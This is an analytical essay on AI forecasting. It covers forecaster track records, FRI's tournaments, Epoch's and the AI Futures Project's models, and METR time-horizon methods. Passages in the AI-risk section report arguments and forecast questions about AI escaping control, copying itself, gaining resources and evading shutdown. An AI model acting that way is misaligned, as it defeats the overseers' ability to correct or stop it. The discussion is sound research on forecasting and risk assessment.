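Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, going from 2% to 4% takes 0.71 units of progress, while going from 10% to 12% takes only 0.20. If a year of progress raises a score from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress would raise a score of 10% to about 18%, but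 a forecaster might add two points and expect 12%. Neither error requires a mistaken belief about AI itself, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both.

The timing of his check makes the forecasters look somewhat worse than they may turn out to be. If a model reaches three hours in April, the forecast for December is already known to be too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be identified until the year ends. Todd's median forecast for AI company revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may yet prove too optimistic. A fair score has to cover all the questions with the same deadline, including those on which little has happened.

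### The 2022 tournament and Epoch's model

FRI had already used a more elaborate method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast catastrophic risks, which need separate treatment, and ordinary quantities such as spending on AI training. They discussed their forecasts over four stages, and FRI rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. An analyst can read these arguments to see what participants expected to change, as well as the numbers they settled on.

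The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some forecasters argued for slow growth because they thought the cost of the largest training runs had stalled at around $10 million, and others because they expected a shortage of training data to keep models small. The median forecast for spending on the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest reasonable run in 2023 was worth $60 million, so the superforecasters' median seems to have been too low a year before its deadline, and the experts' median was closer.

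Epoch's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023, offered another way to use these forecasts. It calculates when AI will become transformative, which FRI defined as a year in which world GDP is more than 15% above its previous record. The condition for this is roughly

spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ computation required.

Epoch estimates the right-hand side from scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers use more computation to train them. Epoch's model draws a value for every uncertain input, finds the year in which the left-hand side catches up, and repeats this many times. The probability for a given year is the share of runs in which the left-hand side has caught up by then.

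In a post written with FRI, Rose Hadshar replaced three of Epoch's inputs (the rate of algorithmic progress, current spending and growth in spending) with the tournament's forecasts.

| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic improvement per year | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
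| Median date from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2070, forecast directly | none | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending affected the dates most. But even with the superforecasters' own cautious inputs, the model produced a probability fourteen times higher than the one they gave when FRI asked them directly.

This happened because Hadshar changed only those three inputs and kept everything else from Epoch, including the amount of computation required and the assumption that reaching it is enough. The forecasters had never agreed to either. A forecaster can expect computing to grow at a certain rate and still doubt that more computing will produce such capable AI, or that capable AI would make the world economy grow by 15% in a year.

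The size of the gap roughly shows how strongly the forecasters must have doubted the rest of the model. If a forecaster gives the model a probability w of being right, and the model implies a 53% chance by 2070, the forecaster's overall probability should be at least 0.53w. The superforecasters' direct forecast of 3.75% therefore means w can be at most 7%. For the experts, the maximum is about 25%. These figures are approximate because the forecasts are group medians. Still, the superforecasters' answers make sense only if they were almost sure that the model was wrong, even though nobody had yet been able to test it.

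Their direct answers weren't very stable either. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of such growth by 2100 was 2.75%, lower than the 3.75% they later gave for 2070. An analyst who relies on direct forecasts should check them by asking forecasters to estimate the components as well as the total. If the components imply a different total, the forecaster should say which missing consideration explains the difference.

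### Models that calculate a date

The AI Futures Project relies more heavily on modelling than FRI does. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress then accelerates dramatically, along with a timelines model. One version of the model starts from METR's current time horizon, sets the horizon an AI system would need to replace human programmers, and calculates how long the doublings between the two will take. It then adjusts for how much AI will speed up its own development, an effect that a plain trend doesn't include.

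If the next doubling takes T days and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, k doublings take

T (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r) days.

The earlier comparison of curves used a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, a doubling time of 120 days, and an r of either 1 or 0.9. (When r is 1, the total is simply kT.) With the same numbers, the time needed to reach various horizons is:

| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
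|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 15 months | 13 months |
| One year of work | 29 months | 21 months |
| Ten years of work | 42 months | 27 months |
| A thousand years of work | 68 months | 33 months |

If doubling times shrink, even a huge error in the required horizon has a limited effect on the estimated date. The choice of r has a larger effect, and the data aren't enough to determine r.

titotal, a pseudonymous critic, attacked this part of the model in 2025. With the authors' own median parameters, and the accelerating curve starting at once, titotal calculated that AI would go from tasks of a thousand working years to tasks of ten thousand in about five weeks. Developers couldn't add much computing, data or staff in that time, so titotal asked what would cause the improvement. In the example above, the same step takes 57 days, compared with 13 months if the doubling time stays constant.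 The authors could answer that AI systems would be doing the research by then, but their model counted that effect separately, so titotal suspected them of counting it twice.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It made the overall pace of progress grow with AI's abilities, which implied that progress had been much slower in the past than it really was. titotal proposed adding human and AI contributions together and letting only the AI part grow. Any analyst can run this kind of check, and it doesn't require waiting for new results.

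Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the model's authors, agreed that it contained mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They kept their main conclusion, that AI could plausibly surpass human programmers by 2027, and challenged critics to build something better. Other readers suspected that the authors had chosen the parameters to match their intuitions. Lifland agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, but replied that the modelling had also changed their minds and had helped persuade Kokotajlo to move his date to 2028. This is some evidence that the model's results did not just reflect what its authors already believed.

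AI Futures Project's next version, *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, moved the dates much further, putting the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A major reason was that the project now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. According to the project's August 2026 update, the new model still depends on METR's time horizons to help set how much effective compute an automated coder needs. It therefore has little data for the range that matters most, beyond METR's 16-hour limit.

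The scenario has been more accurate than criticism of its model might suggest. Todd, citing one of the project's updates, writes that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, an event the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. However, the scenario underestimated revenue growth. It gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

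Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and that his median was already 2028. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, events should usually turn out slower than its most likely path. A lag behind *AI 2027* therefore doesn't mean that its forecasters were too optimistic on average.

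### Are experts too slow?

LEAP's results and the survey's mathematics forecast support the common claim that experts underestimate AI, but the claim fits benchmarks and mathematics much better than the wider economy, where most forecasters correctly expected little change. It also hides large differences among experts. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

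Todd found that people who run AI companies, by contrast, have tended to be slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen. Some missed by more. In late 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. At the end of 2025, the best models still failed half the time on programming tasks that take a person several hours. In the same article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that hasn't passed.

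Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. His median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028. Later, when the new model came out, his median date for an automated coder was late 2029. (The project defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that three months later he had moved that date to mid-2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November he thought the intelligence explosion would come in 2027 "after all".

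A revised forecast doesn't prove that the old one was wrong, although a move to a later date is often cited as proof that the earlier date was too aggressive. If revisions were proof, Kokotajlo's move towards 2029 would have counted against the fast forecasters in December 2025, and his return to 2027 would count in their favour now, although neither milestone has arrived. The dates given by AI Impacts' respondents keep moving earlier, which shows that recent progress surprised them, but not whether 2042 is too late or too early.

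An analyst should also ask what led experts to revise a forecast. Mother Jones describes METR's November report on Anthropic as the most influential new evidence behind the latest wave of alarm. Anthropic redacted the most important data in that report, so outsiders can see that well-informed people changed their minds but can't check how far the evidence justified the change.

### What a forecaster's record shows

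The questions that forecasters have already answered mostly concern one or two years of progress, and most of the answers depend on the same thing. If AI improves faster than expected, benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue will all tend to beat their forecasts together. For n questions with an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent questions that would give as much information about a forecaster's average bias is about

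n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.7, the five rows in the table of LEAP forecasts provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent questions. They show quite clearly that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress in this period, but not that they always do. Forecasts of slower progress would have looked good if progress had returned to its old trend in 2025, which was reasonable to expect at the time.

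Forecasters' records can also fail to carry over from one subject to another. The superforecasters had the best records on geopolitical questions, yet they underestimated AI more than the experts did, even over periods of a year or two. A good record on benchmarks may not carry over to questions about the 2040s either, because those depend on things that short-range questions barely test, including whether AI can take over research and how quickly companies adopt it.

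For the same reason, an analyst can't correct a long-range forecast by applying the errors from short-range ones. FrontierMath scores came within a few points of Todd's forecast for 2030 more than three years early. That doesn't justify making every expert's date for the automation of all work earlier in the same proportion, because a computer can check the answers to mathematical problems but not the results of most jobs. Forecasters also learn from their errors. Todd had corrected his main ones by the end of 2025, so adjusting his later forecasts for them would correct them twice.

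A forecaster's track record is most useful for long-range questions if they said in advance what should happen along the way. *AI 2027* deserves credit for doing this, which made its story about superintelligence partly checkable. But the events that anyone can score so far come before AI takes over AI research in the scenario, and people who reject the idea of an intelligence explosion could have predicted many of them too. The most informative intermediate questions are those the two sides would answer differently, such as how much faster a company's research goes once AI writes nearly all of its code.

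## Estimating risks that have no record

AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or a world war, so an analyst estimating that risk has no trend to extend. The absence of such events is still evidence, but its strength depends on how many chances a catastrophe had to happen and how closely those chances resembled future ones.

Human extinction raises a further difficulty because nobody can look back on a record that includes it. People who survived a century with a high risk of extinction would find no extinction in their history, just like people who survived a century with almost no risk.

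### What a clean record shows

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same dangerous task n times and it never succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, the analyst sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 20 trials in which the event did not occur, the bound is 3/20, or 15% (13.9% without the approximation).

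Laplace's rule gives the probability that the next trial will produce the event. It starts by treating every value of p, the event's probability in each trial, as equally likely. After n trials without the event, the probability for the next trial is 1/(n + 2), so after 20 trials it is 1/22, or 4.5%. The same reasoning gives a 49% chance of at least one event in the next 20 trials, so 20 trials without the event provide little reassurance about a system that people will use thousands of times. The result also depends on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1 and lowers the probability for the next trial to 2.4%.

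An evaluator needs about 3,000 clean trials to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%. Repeated attempts by one model can provide that many, but not if each trial has to be a new model, since each company releases only a few a year.

New models also break the assumption that p stays the same, because developers build each one to be more capable than the last. Suppose 20 successive models have each gone into use without a disaster. The rule of three gives a bound of 15% for the next one. Now suppose, as an invented example, that the probability of disaster doubled with every release, which a clean record can't rule out. The record would then be compatible with a probability as high as 86% for the twentieth model, because the early models would have carried little risk, and it would give no bound for the twenty-first.

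The bound also weakens if a test misses some dangerous behaviour. If the test detects only half of it, 20 clean trials give an upper bound of 30%.

### Which past cases count

An analyst can apply Laplace's rule to extinction, but the answer depends almost entirely on where the count starts. A count from 1956, when AI research got its name, gives seventy years without an AI-caused extinction and implies a 51% chance of one by 2100. A count from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago, implies a chance of about 0.02% of extinction from any cause over the same period. Neither figure is credible, because the first comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption and the second assumes that the coming decades are no riskier than those of the Stone Age.

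The dispute over AI catastrophe has the same structure, but the arguments on each side are better. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, presents many of these arguments, collected from forecasters and researchers in 2023.

Sceptics of extinction risk from AI start from the historical record. None of the thousands of technologies people have adopted, including those designed to kill, has come close to killing everyone. Species also rarely set out to exterminate each other; one sceptic pointed out, for example, that people have never tried to kill every cockroach. For AI to cause extinction by 2100, it would have to become powerful enough, acquire goals that favour killing everyone, escape human control, and then reach survivors in remote places. If each step had a 20% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 0.16%. Sceptics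 add that long theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that nobody has shown that AI systems will tend to develop such extreme goals.

People who are more worried reply that past technologies were tools that people operated, while the systems in dispute would be more capable than people. They think the closest precedent is the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents. AI wouldn't have to hate people to destroy them, just as humans didn't have to hate those animals. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for almost any goal, which researchers call instrumental convergence, so systems with very different goals might all come into conflict with humans. Survival also requires researchers to find a way to control such systems, companies to use it, and governments to restrain those that don't. If there were four such conditions,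 each with an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be only 41%.

Both precedents are weak on the points that matter most to their supporters. Most species survived the arrival of humans, and one of the worried participants lowered an estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out. People are also designing AI, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans. But the sceptics in the project gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. No earlier technology did that, so the record of earlier technologies is weak evidence of what would follow.

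Very low estimates are hard to defend from precedent alone. A forecaster who gives even a 5% chance that the right estimate is 20% has to put the overall risk at 1% or more. A sceptic can fairly object that the same argument would set a minimum probability for any frightening story that enough clever people believed.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* debated the burden of proof. One suggested that people worried about AI rely on long arguments only because they are predicting a break with history, while sceptics can point to the record. Another agreed, but replied that a position which is harder to argue for is usually less likely to be true.

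### The tournament's estimates

FRI's 2022 tournament quantified this disagreement. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimates for all causes come from Longterm Wiki's summary of the tournament, and those for AI come from Rosenberg and colleagues.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
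| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last two rows specialised in AI. Their median estimate for extinction was eight times the superforecasters', and the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from general outlook rather than beliefs about AI.

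There is no obvious reason to believe one group over the other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that he hadn't noticed any experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning. But he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes the experts as including well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate on short-range questions.

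### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

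The participants debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

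By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Such a small change is also not very unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in similar projects, only about 34% reported a clear change of belief.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each one, they gave the probability of a yes and their estimate of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the estimate for a no from

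P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no).

The table gives the medians for five questions. Before any answer, the medians were 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
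| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. If the safety researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6% and the sceptics' would stay the same, narrowing the gap. But both groups think the researchers probably won't, and in that case the concerned group's median would rise to about 32% and the gap would widen. Economic growth, though often discussed in debates about AI, made no difference to the median member of either group.

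The first question in the table would narrow the gap the most, but not by much. For the pair on whom it had a typical effect, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the expected gap, weighted by the probability of each answer, would fall from about 23 percentage points to just under 22. A yes would widen the gap to 30 points because the concerned participant would become far more worried. A no would narrow it to 19, so agreement would come mostly from years passing without the danger appearing.

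The formula above means that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. If they did, their estimate should already be higher. The small changes that the sceptics expected therefore don't prove that they were stubborn.

The gap also depends heavily on which harm a question describes.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
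| Death of over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of a wider set of severe harms, by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of that wider set, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The wider set of outcomes includes extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The groups' estimates for this set by 2100 differ by a factor of less than five, compared with more than 150 for existential catastrophe. They disagree most about whether AI will kill everyone, and how soon. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Reporting only the extinction figures would make the sceptics seem much less worried than they were.

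These medians come from 22 people whom FRI chose because they disagreed, so the medians can't represent the views of forecasters or AI researchers in general. They are more useful for showing which events would change people's minds.

### A trial and a warning about biology

Researchers can measure part of a risk before the harm happens. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with help from mid-2025 AI models or with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

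In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* warned that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors who wanted to cause harm. This warning is compatible with the trial's result because the two concern different people and different models. Mythos 5 came out about a year after the models in the trial. Both findings could hold even for the same model, because a novice may fail through poor laboratory technique, which written advice does little to fix, while a well-funded team can hire people with that technique and may gain more from help with planning, design or troubleshooting.

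The trial also could not rule out a sizeable effect on novices. Its percentages correspond to about four out of 77 people finishing with AI and five out of 76 without. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have made novices much less likely to finish or almost three times as likely. The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models let most novices do this work, but weak evidence against a smaller increase from a low starting rate.

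Anthropic's warning is a forward-looking judgement about what certain people could do. It was limited, because Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. A trial that gave 2026 models to trained teams and found no benefit would be evidence against the warning. Repeating the novice trial with those models would show whether the earlier result still holds, but would provide little evidence about experts.

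### Acting on what nobody can rule out

A company can restrict a model only after tests show that it is dangerous, or it can restrict the model until tests show that it is safe. Under the second rule, the company acts on the upper end of its risk estimate instead of the middle, which makes sense when the model could do much more harm than a delay would.

OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Roughly, that level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It classed the model as Critical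 on 1 September and began giving it to selected organisations two days later. The publicly released version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

These precautions delayed OpenAI's own work. They also affect defenders, since a model that refuses to look for serious flaws also refuses people who want to fix them. Both problems get worse if the rule applies too often. By the rule of three, ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 300 independent attempts with no successes, and no number of attempts can rule out every way of using a model. If a company demands near certainty, every strong model will fail, and the classification will no longer separate the more dangerous models from the rest.

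Critics can also object that the rule replaces measurement. "Cannot rule out" could describe a model that came close to a dangerous ability in hundreds of careful tests, or one that nobody tested properly. Once the restrictions are in place, the company has less reason to find out how capable the model is. This is a good objection to using the phrase alone, but it doesn't justify waiting for proof of danger before restricting a model, because a company that releases a dangerous model while it finishes testing may not be able to undo the harm.

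A company can answer much of the objection by deciding before the tests what result would rule out the danger, and then publishing what the model did. It should also set a date for retesting, so that a temporary precaution doesn't become permanent by default. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that AI had reached the Critical level. Without such results, an analyst shouldn't plot that date as the day AI reached the level, because better tests of the same model might have led to an earlier or later announcement.

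## Finding the assumption behind a disagreement

Two estimates can disagree only if they describe the same thing. Before looking for the assumption that separates them, an analyst should check that both cover the same quantity, at the same success rate or probability, as of the same date and under the same conditions. This check greatly reduces some disagreements about AI and increases a few.

### Three dates for AGI

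In the spring and summer of 2026, forecasters gave dates for advanced AI that were more than twenty years apart. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave mid-2028, forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus gave October 2032, and the expert panel at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave 2050. Each is the median date for a different event, although all three are easy to quote as dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

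| Forecasters | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI system | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| FRI's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
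| FRI's experts, April–May 2026 | Same as above | 2050 |

Kokotajlo's event concerns one occupation at one kind of company. FRI's covers nearly every desk job, so its date depends on whichever of those jobs AI masters last. Metaculus's harder question includes a physical test in which the system must assemble a model car. The median forecasts for Metaculus's easier and harder milestones are four years apart, based on about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively. Definitions can make a much larger difference. The dates for the two milestones in AI Impacts' survey were 69 years apart in the 2023 round and 56 in the December 2024 round.

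To find out how much of the 22-year gap between Kokotajlo and FRI's experts comes from definitions, an analyst would have to ask each side to forecast the other's event. If FRI's experts expected an automated coder in 2030, the difference in definitions would explain about 20 of the 22 years, and the two sides would hardly disagree about coding. If Kokotajlo instead expected FRI's version of AGI in 2030, the difference in definitions would explain less than two years, and the rest would be a real disagreement.

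The AI Futures Project's later forecasts suggest that it expects AGI soon after automated coding. The project thinks AI will probably be able to automate AI research completely in 2027. Zvi disagreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* in November 2026, putting the chance somewhat below 50%. Research is harder to automate than coding, yet the project's date for it is now earlier than the date Kokotajlo gave in April for an automated coder. The project's forecasters think that AI able to do AI research will rapidly improve at everything else. FRI's experts must either doubt this or expect the automation of research to take much longer. Asking them when they expect AI research to be automated would show which.

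The dates of the forecasts matter too. METR's November report on Anthropic led many people to expect AGI sooner, but FRI's panel had answered months before it appeared. Anyone who compares the panel's 2050 with the AI Futures Project's newest forecast would mistake the effect of half a year of news for a disagreement.

FRI's date also depends on a condition. The panel's median probability that most of its members would agree AGI existed before 2100 was 80%, and 2050 is the experts' median date if that happens. The overall chance for any year before 2100 is therefore

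P(AGI by year y) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year y, if it arrives before 2100).

For 2050, this gives 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. That median would be about 2062 if the experts spread the remaining half of their probability evenly between 2050 and 2100, and somewhat earlier if they put more of it in the first decades. These figures are approximate because both inputs are medians across a panel. Removing the condition widens the gap with Kokotajlo's date to around 30 years.

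Other forecasts assume that companies and governments do nothing to slow AI down. On that assumption, Zvi would be surprised, though not shocked, if AI was still not close to automating AI research by the end of 2028. FRI's panel, by contrast, could account for a possible slowdown.

Warnings often describe events that the speaker thinks are less likely than not. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. A person could put that chance at 10% and still give a median date for such an event that is many years away. According to the same article, even people who fear such disasters generally agree that the disasters are more likely to be a few years away than a few months away.

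### Is 50% success enough?

People also disagree because they have different success rates in mind. In May 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" METR's graph by solving nearly all the tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at an arbitrary success rate of 50%, and that the tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. Marcus considers unreliability the key problem with generative AI, and a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't measure progress on it. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticised METR's choice of 50% a year earlier in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

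An agent that succeeds 50% of the time can be good enough if a person reviews each result and discards the failures. One of Marcus's readers pointed out that the same agent would be a disaster if its work went straight to customers. METR partly agrees with Marcus. It says a success rate of 98% or more may be needed before a task is worth automating, if reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify.

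METR's formula shows how much difference a stricter success rate makes. It gives a model's chance of success at a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. To find the 80% horizon, the analyst sets the chance to 0.8 and solves for t:

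1 + (t/h)^β = 1/0.8 = 1.25

(t/h)^β = 1/4

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For any other success rate p, 1/p − 1 replaces the 1/4.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its β is about 0.6. On the same curve, its 95% horizon would be about 5 minutes. Marcus is therefore right that the success rate greatly affects the horizon.

The effect on dates is smaller. Going from 70 minutes to 12 hours takes 3.4 doublings. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days from models since 2024 and 131 days from models since 2023, so this takes 10 to 14 months. Someone who requires 80% success should therefore expect each milestone on METR's tasks about a year later than someone who accepts 50%. Requiring 95% would add 21 to 31 months.

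These delays are constant only if β is. At OpenAI, the 50% horizon on internal research tasks appears to have doubled about every five months in 2026, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. If that continues, the delay from requiring a higher success rate will keep growing. Marcus's objection is therefore more serious for real work than for METR's benchmark.

METR can't extend its measurements to a 99% success rate. It would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

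Marcus also expects the doublings to end. He attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers, which probably help most in coding and mathematics. This is an assumption about what causes progress, so changing the success rate can't test it.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Once two estimates describe the same thing, an analyst can use a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis to look for the assumption that makes them differ. The analyst changes one assumption, keeps the others fixed and records how much the result changes.

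A debate in late 2025 shows how this can settle an argument. The post *How to game the METR plot* suggested that METR's exponential trend might come almost automatically from the logistic curve in the formula above. Its author could reproduce the trend from each model's overall accuracy, without knowing which tasks the model had solved. A METR employee then replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth. Another reader estimated success at each task length mainly from tasks of similar length, and got wider intervals but a similar trend. The post's author began to accept that the choice of curve didn't matter for the trend.

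The author's objection to the tasks themselves still held. Only 14 of the tasks in METR's original suite took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but at none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. There were only six of these longer tasks, and most came from cybersecurity contests. A company could raise its models' horizons considerably by training them for such contests, even without meaning to influence METR's results.

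METR's March 2026 note tests the horizon estimates more systematically. METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

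Until 3 March, METR's calculation also included a penalty on large values of β. Such penalties, called regularisation, are a common way to avoid extreme estimates, but this one made every curve too shallow. A strong model's horizon is near the end of the suite, so most of the data come from shorter tasks, and a shallower curve through those data reaches 50% at a longer task length. For weak models, the penalty shortened the estimated horizon. The mistake therefore made progress look slightly faster than it was, and raised the estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 14.5.

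METR next tried curves that would be less distorted by a few failures on very short tasks. It capped the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, used curves that allow for more unexpected results, and gave every model the same β. It also tried methods that estimate success from tasks of similar length without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most methods lowered the 50% estimate, and many raised the 80% estimate.

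These results also affect Marcus's objection. If every model has the same β, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls to about 8 hours 20 minutes and its 80% horizon rises to about 1 hour 35 minutes. Requiring 80% success then delays a milestone by 7 to 10 months instead of 10 to 14.

METR compared the curves using cross-validation. It fitted each curve to all but one family of tasks, predicted the model's results on the family left out, and repeated this for every family. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, because similar tasks would have remained in the data. The curve with the same β for every model predicted best, although several others, including METR's standard one, did about as well. This is a reason to take the estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes seriously, but it doesn't settle the question. METR has few tasks longer than 12 hours, so cross-validation mostly tests how well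 a curve predicts success on shorter ones.

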